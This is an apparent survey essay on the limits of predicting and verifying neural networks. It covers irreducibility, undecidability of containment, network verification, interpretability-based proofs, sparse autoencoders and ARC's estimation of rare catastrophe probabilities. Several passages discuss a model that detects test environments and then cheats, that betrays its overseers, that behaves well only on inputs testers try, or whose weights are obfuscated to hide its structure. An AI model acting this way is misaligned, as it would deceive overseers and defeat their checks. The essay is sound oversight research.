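Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, investigated whether an irreducible process can still be predictable in outline. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and translated each block into a single coarse cell, which discards some of the information. They then looked for a new automaton that correctly describes how the coarse cells change. If *A* is the original automaton, *B* the new one and *C* the translation, every starting row *a* must satisfy

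$$C\left(f_A^{\,T t}\, a\right) = f_B^{\,t}\, C(a)$$

Here *f* is one step of an automaton, and *T* is the number of original steps in one coarse step. Running the original for *T* steps and then translating the result must give the same row as translating first and then running the new automaton for one coarse step.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and gave each block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. These blocks follow rule 128 exactly, so the shortcut for rule 128 also works for them. The prediction is correct but contains little information. After 30 steps of rule 146, a block is all ones only if the 63 cells in and around it were all ones at the start, which has a chance of 1 in 2<sup>63</sup> in a random starting row. The prediction is therefore almost all zeros and omits the smaller structures that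 make rule 146 look complicated.

The result for rule 110 matters more in principle, because Israeli and Goldenfeld know of no other rule among the 256 that anyone has proved irreducible. They found that rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010, which can occur only in the starting row. If each block of five cells is coded as 1 when it is 01010 and as 0 otherwise, every coarse cell is 0 from the first coarse step on. *Prediction* (2010) says rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse behaviour trivial.

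A trivial prediction can still be valuable to an overseer. Rule 110 never generates the sequence 01010, and anyone can prove this by checking 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 cases, because five cells depend on only seven cells in the row before. The result holds however long the automaton runs. If 01010 represented a fraudulent payment, a few minutes' work would rule out fraud permanently, even though there is no shortcut to predicting the system's exact future. However, an overseer would be lucky to find that the behavior it cares about can be ruled out this way.

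Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They could not do this for the other 16, which include rules 30, 45 and 106, and they do not know whether the reason was a lack of computing power or something deeper. Their result shows that exact behaviour can be irreducible while some coarse behaviour is easy to predict. They restrict their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. A trained network has billions of different weights instead of one rule that applies everywhere, so the result does not show that networks have useful coarse descriptions.

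Chaos also limits prediction, as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains. In a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially, so measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. After about ten days, weather simulations are worse than guesses from historical averages. An overseer can make an exact copy of a network, but not of the weather or the people that the network has to deal with. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not, unless the statistics themselves change unpredictably or the system behaves in qualitatively different ways depending on how it starts.

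### Park's argument against fine-grained interpretability

In the essay *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Park argues that irreducibility makes it unrealistic to predict an advanced AI system from the details of its network. He starts from ecology, where researchers cannot list in advance every feature of an environment that will matter to a species. Species also affect each other in complicated ways and can together create situations that have never existed before. Park expects the same of a highly capable AI system and its surroundings. If he is right, the most efficient way to predict the system is to run it in exactly the environment where it will work, and knowledge of its internal activity offers no shortcut.

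He cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards, as a warning. He thinks it failed because the brain is irreducible. Commenters on the essay suggest that excessive ambition and poor management explain the failure at least as well.

Park accepts that some coarse predictions are possible. An ecologist may be unable to say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but can sometimes roughly predict the overall mix of species. Evolutionary biologists can explain from a simple principle why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring. Park thinks such predictions remain reliable in new circumstances but cover only a few aspects of a system. He therefore prefers simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions an AI system can take, to plans that depend on reading its internal activity.

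A commenter named Erik replies that detailed facts about a network may support rough predictions. Suppose researchers find a computation that seems to check whether the system is still in a test environment. If they change the computation's output and the system starts trying to cheat people, they have learned something important without predicting any particular action. Similarly, someone who discovers that a chess program searches through possible continuations and assigns high values to winning positions can guess that it plays well without running it. Erik calls his test-environment example unrealistically optimistic, but sees nothing in the argument from irreducibility that rules it out.

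Beth, another commenter, objects that the argument would also apply to people. They are at least as complicated as AI systems, yet others predict them quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agrees, but says his main point was how hard it is to identify someone's intentions by examining their brain alone. He notes that biologists worked out what animals strive for almost entirely from behaviour, and still know little about which genes produce an animal's sex drive. He expects an intention to deceive to be just as hard to find in a network.

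That is a reasonable prediction about the difficulty of the research, but it does not follow from irreducibility. A third commenter points out that irreducibility divides systems into two groups, although predictability is a matter of degree. Ecological models often fail in new circumstances, whereas chemical models usually hold up, and nobody knows in advance which kind the models of neural networks will resemble.

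In a further reply, Park argues that researchers cannot be sure an explanation of a network will hold in an environment they have not tested. They cannot, for example, construct a world in which someone has broken the encryption that protects the internet. But this difficulty applies equally to his preferred method, running a copy of the system, because an overseer cannot run the copy in an unknown environment either. Erik also notes that running a system to test whether it would betray its overseers means either giving it a real opportunity to do so or fooling it into believing that it has one. Reading the system avoids this problem.

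### What undecidability rules out

The strictest limits on prediction come from computability theory. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of programs' input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines.

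Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to safety. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then harms people. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* stops on *I*. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops on a given input, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

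Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system can simulate any program and may receive any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain such systems in every case, where containing a system means blocking it whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. They accept that approximate methods remain possible, with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

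The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because its definition of containment requires the checker to allow every harmless program. A checker that blocks everything it cannot certify, such as payment software with an approved list, can be perfectly safe, but it will also block some harmless programs. The practical question is how many useful programs it still allows.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects on different grounds that Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for arbitrary programs, while an overseer wants to know about one particular program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that complex programs can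 still have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

The earlier preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), makes a similar concession about ordinary software. People run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. The preprint questions whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system.

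Undecidability does not affect a single run of a network with a fixed number of layers, because the network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so an overseer could in principle try them all, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible inputs of 100 tokens.

The theorem may become relevant again for agents, systems that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools. An agent can carry out any computation if its memory can grow without limit and it can write and run its own code. Suppose it is told to run a program it has received and make a payment when the program finishes. Predicting whether it will ever pay requires determining whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. Building systems that do not run arbitrary code, as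 CSER suggests, would avoid this problem but would also remove much of what makes such agents useful.

An overseer can avoid undecidability more easily by setting a time limit. If the overseer shuts the agent down after a million steps, the question is only whether it pays within a million steps, and the overseer can settle that by running a copy with the same inputs. Real computers also have finite memory, so strictly speaking every question about them is decidable, and the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find the answer.

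### The cost of verifying a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs is NP-complete. A ReLU is a very common type of unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Anyone given an input that violates the property can quickly confirm the violation. But nobody knows a method that always quickly finds such an input or shows that there is none, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

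The difficulty comes from the number of cases. If a verifier knew which units were passing their input on and which were outputting zero, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve efficiently. But *n* units have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Many of these may be impossible, as in a network with two units that computes

$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

There could be four combinations, but *x* and −*x* cannot both be positive, and both are zero only if *x* is zero. For any other *x*, only two combinations are possible, and in both the output equals *x*. The whole network therefore has a very short account, which is that it returns its input.

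Reluplex, the verification method of Katz and colleagues, exploits such savings. It starts with trial values that may violate some of the ReLU conditions and corrects them step by step. It splits a unit into its two cases, and examines each separately, only when necessary. The researchers tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The number of combinations, 2<sup>300</sup>, is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, but Reluplex could ignore many of the units. It proved, for instance, that the networks' output is always "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "no conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

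NP-completeness therefore concerns the hardest cases and does not show that a particular network is hard to verify. Large networks may still be hard to verify, since one the size of V4-Pro may offer fewer savings than the experiment found or have too many units. A verifier also needs the property in mathematical form. An engineer can define a collision course using numbers for distance and direction, but nobody has a comparable formula for deceiving a user.

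### Programs that hide their structure

A short and quick account of a program may exist but be impossible to find in practice. Programmers can obfuscate code by rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. As ARC notes, most cryptographers believe that a strong form of this, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible for any program, including a neural network. Roughly, if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. One of the two might be a simple program with some padding and the other very hard to understand, and someone reading the obfuscated version could not tell that the simple one exists.

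The overseer can still run an obfuscated program and observe what it does, but loses the advantage of reading it, which matters most for rare events. ARC accepts that if someone deliberately obfuscated a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes watching the training instead and recording structure as it forms.

Cryptography shows only how well someone might deliberately hide a network's structure. Ordinary training adjusts weights to reduce errors, not to hide structure, so the networks it produces may be far easier to read than an obfuscated program.

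## The case that a network can be explained briefly enough to check

Mechanistic interpretability rests on the expectation that ordinary training leaves regular algorithms in a network's weights. If it does, a description of those algorithms would be shorter than a list of the weights. An overseer could derive the network's behaviour from that description with less work than running the network on every input.

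### Explanations as compressed descriptions

The main reason to expect regular algorithms is that networks give correct answers to inputs they never received in training. A network can memorise its training examples, but to answer new cases correctly it has to use some regularity they share with the old ones, and regularities make a shorter description possible. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the example of a pendulum, whose equation and starting conditions can replace a long record of its positions. They argue that training data contain such regularities because the world does, and that networks generalise to the extent that they learn these regularities.

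On the "explanatory view", a trained network's internal computations already contain the explanation of its behaviour, and the researcher's task is to extract it. An explanation is faithful only if it produces the same outputs as the network and its intermediate results match the network's activity at every layer. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one gives the same answer as calculating 100 × 101 / 2, but an account of one method is not a faithful account of the other. The difference matters to an overseer because two procedures that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one.

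A shorter description is not always an explanation. A ZIP file is usually no easier to understand than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks memorise some answers and sometimes rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. An explanation can treat memorised facts as a table that a short algorithm uses, but the table is still long, so this does not refute Lillicrap and Kording's point about knowledge of the world.

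### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) devised a way to measure how much an explanation shortens the work of checking a network. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and 8,320 parameters, and they differed only in their random seeds. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million (64<sup>4</sup>) possible inputs.

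A transformer's attention mechanism scores each position in the input, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the positions in proportion to those weights. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number at that position. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. If the input contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, then 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest. Even if the other three numbers are all 49, the 50 gets about 53%.

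The rest of the network copies the number that receives attention. Attention to a number raises the output for that number more than any other output, except for numbers below about 7. Only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention score that depends on position changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The whole explanation is therefore that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

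The explanation needs far fewer attention scores than the full table, which has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of a number and the last number in the input. Such a table is a sum of simple patterns, each of which needs only one list of 64 values for the rows and another for the columns. In these networks, the largest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, and its row values were nearly constant, so a single list of 64 scores can replace almost the whole table.

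### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove that the networks are accurate. Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this minimum never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with this architecture. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

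The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) operations.

The "cubic" proof considers only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the input is 20, 35, 50, 10. If neither 20 nor 35 alone can make the network answer wrongly when 50 is the largest number and 10 the last, a mixture of the two cannot either, because attention averages their effects and the average is never worse than the worse of the two. This leaves at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, combinations to check. Since order hardly matters, the program can assume the least favourable order for each combination without weakening the result much.

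The "sub-cubic" proofs need the rest of the explanation to go through pairs of numbers instead of triples. If the largest number exceeds the others by a wide enough margin, the others get so little attention that the program can assume the worst case for what the network copies from them, without examining each one separately.

| Proof | What the program goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
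|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All inputs | 2<sup>47</sup> | 0.9992 | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 0.953 | 2<sup>14</sup> |
| Sub-cubic | Pairs of numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> | 0.70 | 2<sup>13</sup> |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. However, it does not rule out errors on almost 800,000 inputs. An overseer worried about rare events would have to examine those inputs in some other way.

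The last column of the table counts the values that someone would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is correct. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for every input. The sub-cubic explanation leaves about 2<sup>13</sup> values, roughly the number of parameters in the network. The explanation is therefore far shorter than a table of the network's behaviour but hardly shorter than the network itself. It mainly reduces the computation needed to check the network.

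Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. More compact proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Some proofs replaced the attention table with a single pattern. Among those of equal length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks in which that pattern was more dominant, and the explanation therefore more faithful. The relationship was only moderate, and in the strategy where it was clearest, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

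### How small errors empty a guarantee

The sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 70%, although the networks are right 99.92% of the time. Nearly all of this gap comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. These parts have small effects, but a proof has to hold even if they take the values that would reduce accuracy the most.

The guarantee depends heavily on how carefully the program bounds those effects. One group of proofs approximates the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention. A careful bound on the approximation error gives a guaranteed accuracy of 0.63, while a cruder bound gives about 0.0000034, or roughly 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

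Some of the loss is avoidable. Suppose one quantity is −10 in case A and +10 in case B, and another is +10 in case A and −10 in case B. Their sum is always 0, but a program that takes the minimum of each quantity separately will report a minimum of −20, because it combines values from two different cases. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average of the second quantity in each case into the first before taking the minima. Without this trick, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 0.70 to 0.35.

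The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention table is the product of several smaller tables of weights. Replacing that product with a single pattern causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each smaller table and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

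A later paper, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), contains a formula that shows how this happens in a deep network. If $\varepsilon_{l}$ is the largest possible error after layer *l*, then

$$\varepsilon_{l} \leq K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e$$

where *K* is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and *e* is the new error that the explanation introduces at that layer. If *K* is 2 and *e* is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after the first layer, 0.03 after the second and 1.27 after the seventh. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee is by then empty. The actual error may still be tiny, because errors in different directions often cancel, but the proof can't count on this without a reason why they do.

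Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason. If so, this seriously limits worst-case proofs, even for networks whose main algorithm is simple. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which is the approach ARC takes.

### Proofs for other small networks

The networks that pick the largest number consist only of attention, whereas language models also contain layers of ReLUs or similar units. These layers are harder to compress. Ten successive tables of weights can be multiplied into a single table of the same size, but not when there are ReLUs between them, so an explanation has to account for all ten.

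*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains a ReLU layer in transformers that add two numbers on a dial with 59 positions, as a clock adds hours on a dial with 12. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. Averaging the two points gives a point whose angle is half the sum, so the ReLU layer has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had found this by trying every pair of numbers, which describes the layer's behaviour without compressing the description.

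Yip and colleagues showed how the doubling works. Each ReLU acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, and together the rectangles come close to

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\left(k(a+b-c)\right)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer, φ is an angle that differs from one ReLU to the next, and *k* is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when *c* equals *a* + *b*, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The maximum error of the rectangle approximation depends on the rectangles' widths, which a program can read from the weights. The program therefore goes through the layer's 512 ReLUs once instead of evaluating all of them on 59<sup>2</sup> = 3,481 pairs of inputs. The same explanation held in another 150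 transformers.

Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. Two research groups had studied networks that learned to combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects) and had reached incompatible conclusions about the algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both groups had missed and based a new explanation on it. They tried to turn all three explanations into proofs, but got no useful guarantee from the two earlier ones. For networks that combine permutations of five objects, the new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for those networks. However, a factor of three is a small saving,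 and the task has only 120<sup>2</sup> = 14,400 inputs.

### Lists of features

People had to work out each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. For language models, researchers need a method that finds the parts of an explanation automatically. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large learned list. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the autoencoder should ideally have separate features for cats and cars.

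Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\right) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

The list *h* contains the model's internal activity at one layer for one token. In the small version of the language model GPT-2, it has 768 numbers. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ turn this list into a much longer one, with one entry per feature. The function φ, which may be a ReLU, sets most entries to zero. The decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuild the original list by adding up a fixed pattern for each active feature, scaled by its strength. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *h* accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. Another program labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it.

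The labels are only as reliable as the autoencoder, which is a stand-in for the model. The autoencoder's training does not ensure that its features are the ones the model uses. Ladner and Althoff show that slightly rewording an input can replace most of the dominant features with others, although they note that the model's behaviour sometimes changes too.

A related design, the transcoder, imitates what a ReLU layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the input. This comes closer to explaining a computation, but the task is harder, and on GPT-2 transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders. Crosscoders use one list of features to rebuild the activity of many layers at once, which lets researchers follow a feature through the network.

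### Scoring an explanation by its length

Researchers can make a sparse autoencoder look better just by enlarging it. With more features, it can describe the same activity using fewer of them at a time, since one narrow feature may replace several broad ones. In the extreme case, it has a separate feature for every input, so only one is active at a time and the explanation is a useless look-up table.

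The principle of minimum description length prevents this by counting everything that a reader would need to reconstruct the data. The score of an explanation *E* for data *x* is

$$L(E) = |E| - \log_2 P(x \mid E)$$

where |*E*| is the length of the explanation in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. If the explanation gives the actual data a probability of 1/8, the correction costs 3 bits. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total.

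For example, a layer with 768 numbers at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits per token. An autoencoder with 32,768 features needs 15 bits to name a feature and perhaps 8 for its strength, so 20 active features take 460 bits. If the remaining errors take another 2 bits per number, the total is 1,996 bits, about a third of the original. The decoder patterns take up about 200 million bits, but spread over a billion tokens they add only 0.2 bits to each. The look-up table needs a 6,144-bit pattern for every token, so it saves nothing, even though it has the fewest possible active features.

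*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders that researchers trained or selected by description length. It reports that this discouraged needless splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose the length of the list. Ayonrinde helped develop the method, so this is not an independent assessment. The paper also proposes a test for explanations that are too easy to adjust. Roughly, an explanation passes if no small change to it would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity, which is the negative of the description length above.

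The right balance between an explanation's length and its accuracy depends on what the overseer wants to do. Errors small enough to ignore when steering a model in a general direction may be far too large for a safety guarantee. A description-length score is also a poor measure of rare but catastrophic errors, because a billion accurately described tokens easily outweigh one that the explanation gets wrong.

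### Splitting the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity, but even if it lists every feature correctly, it doesn't explain how activity at one layer produces activity at the next. Parameter decomposition therefore starts with the weights. Braun and colleagues proposed one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it among the early attempts to treat explanation as compression.

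The method writes the complete set of weights, *W*, as a sum of components of the same shape:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

An automatic search adjusts the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The search selects those few by "attribution", which estimates how strongly each component influences a given output. If a network had stored a thousand unrelated facts, the ideal result would be a thousand components, only one of which matters for any one question.

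This shortens the explanation of a single answer, because the reader can ignore the other 999 components. It does not necessarily shorten the explanation of the whole network, which still has to cover all thousand. The components also help oversight because together they account for every weight. If the search finds no simple component for some part of the network, the overseer can at least see and measure the part left unexplained. By comparison, a list of features that researchers derived from ordinary text may entirely miss behaviour that ordinary text never triggers.

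### How large a network the proofs have reached

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tries to derive proofs from crosscoders automatically, so that nobody has to write a new proof for each task. Its main test case is a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The resulting bounds are informative for a single ReLU layer but not for the whole model.

One reason is that features interact. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, a ReLU outputs 1. Applied to each feature separately, the ReLU would output 3 and 0, for a total of 3. An explanation that treats the features one by one gets their combined effect wrong, and the proof has to allow for the difference. The researchers reduced the problem by training crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one dominant feature. In the model's second layer, the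 dominant features alone then preserved 63% of the performance recovered with all the features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But penalising interactions too heavily made the crosscoder less accurate overall.

Other researchers analyze somewhat larger models by proving less. Ladner and Althoff calculate how much a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a GPT-2 layer's activity can differ from the original, at most, for any input within a limited region. In one of the earliest layers, they could typically prove that no number is off by more than 1. The errors grew in later layers, where they think the errors are too large for meaningful interpretation. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so weakness in the proof method can't be the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. The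 method still treats each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot follow a set of inputs through the entire model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves statements about attention that hold for small changes to a particular input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies an explanation of how a model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks, covering three connections inside the model and 1,280 prompts. To make verification possible, the researchers first removed some of the model's standard operations and replaced several attention components with programs, so their proof is about the modified model.

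*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) surveys this work and concludes that proofs based on interpretability still apply only to small models. The whole-model proof already fails for the story-writing model, and V4-Pro has about 50,000 times as many parameters. Full proofs have succeeded only for one-layer networks that perform a simple mathematical task. These proofs show that an explanation can greatly reduce the computation needed to check a network, but they provide little evidence that this will work for a capable language model.

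### Whether human concepts are enough

Even a complete and faithful explanation is useless to a person who cannot understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can understand such explanations the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about the behavior of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, without arguments for it, and do not specify the class of systems.

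A network that uses concepts people lack may still be explainable to them if they can learn those concepts, as someone from the 11th century could have learned the physics behind an air conditioner. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those that no translation or teaching could convey. If such concepts play an important part in a network's computations, interpretability may fail for human overseers, even if its tools work well.

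Universal computation gives only limited support for optimism about oversight. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps something similar holds for understanding. But an overseer that could eventually follow every step may still not grasp the result in time to act on it.

A more practical difficulty is that an explanation for people cannot be shorter than the most efficient encoding of the network's knowledge in concepts they have or can learn. Wu and colleagues' explanation is short for a mathematician who knows how matrices can represent permutations, but anyone else would need to read a textbook first.

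New vocabulary can shorten an explanation. Suppose a concept takes 1,000 words to define and an explanation uses it 100 times. Spelling it out each time takes 100,000 words, whereas defining it once and naming it takes about 1,100. But if half of the 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder were new concepts of this kind, their definitions would run to about 16 million words, or roughly a hundred long novels. Hardly anyone would learn them all, even though a person could understand each one.

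A program can check a proof without understanding these concepts. Wu and colleagues require their checking program to return a valid minimum accuracy even if the explanation it receives is wrong, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. In principle, an overseer could therefore accept an explanation from a much more capable system that it does not trust, and have a simple program check it. The people in charge would have to understand the checking program and the property it guarantees, but not the explanation. They would still need to define that property mathematically, which nobody has yet done for honesty.

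## The case that behaviour can be estimated from the weights

Proofs about large networks fail mainly because a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, does not rely on proofs, and it does not expect people to understand its explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes judging a calculation from the weights by whether it estimates a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs does, for the same amount of computation.

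The average that matters most to ARC is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a model *M* answers an input *x*, and a detector *C* outputs 1 if the answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The probability of a catastrophe is then the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the inputs. Developers who could calculate this probability could train the model to lower it, even if no catastrophe had occurred in testing. If catastrophes are very rare, developers can't estimate the probability by running the model on random inputs.

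Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is the product, 10<sup>−18</sup>. Measuring this directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> random runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden trigger causes all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

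### Best guesses instead of proofs

ARC does not ask for proof that no such trigger exists. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that an absence of structure is often impossible to prove, even where everyone believes in it. For example, the digits of π look as evenly mixed as random digits, but nobody has proved that they are. ARC's estimators therefore assume there is no structure until someone points it out, and then take it into account. The resulting best guess may be too high or too low, whereas the minimum accuracies that Gross and colleagues calculated are guaranteed.

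ARC expects its explanations to be written in a formal language and used only by an algorithm, so they may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Lillicrap and Kording's argument that capable networks have no short description therefore does not count directly against ARC's approach.

ARC calls such estimates mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose that a network reads 100 bits, and that nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2<sup>100</sup>, or practically zero, because it counts the 100 known outputs but infers nothing from them about the rest. If the network does output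 1 on every input, there should be a reason, and the estimator may change its answer only when it receives that reason. The rule is this strict because a deceptive system might behave well on every input that a tester is likely to try.

The rule can also improve accuracy. Suppose each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average value. If 520 out of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have the value +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can assume that both values are equally common and that knowing one number's value doesn't help predict another's. It then expects the unsampled values to sum to zero, so its estimate is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004, which is much closer to the truth. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption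 but not the second. If either were false, the estimate could be very poor until someone added the missing pattern to the estimator.

The same rule applies inside the network. The estimator cannot assume that two neurons always respond together just because they did on 100 inputs. ARC wants to break a network into pieces that are each too simple to be deceptive. Deception could still arise from how the pieces interact, so the estimator also has to treat them in a way that prevents them from acting together.

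### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, concerns networks of every architecture. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights θ, where *x* is a random input and *c* is a context, such as the question that someone wants to ask about the network. The conjecture is that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every error level ε

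$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random runs, and the estimator may take about as long as those runs would. The context is included so that the explanation can't simply contain the average. It would have to list an answer for every context, and it is too short for that.

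Knowing a network's structure can replace sampling its outputs. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 for 49% of the possible inputs, although a naive calculation gives 50%. It takes about 10,000 random runs to notice the difference. If only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

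The conjecture is only that a method can match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may be effectively random, and no method can do better on that part than checking cases one by one. ARC expects that a method that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, because they contain more structure.

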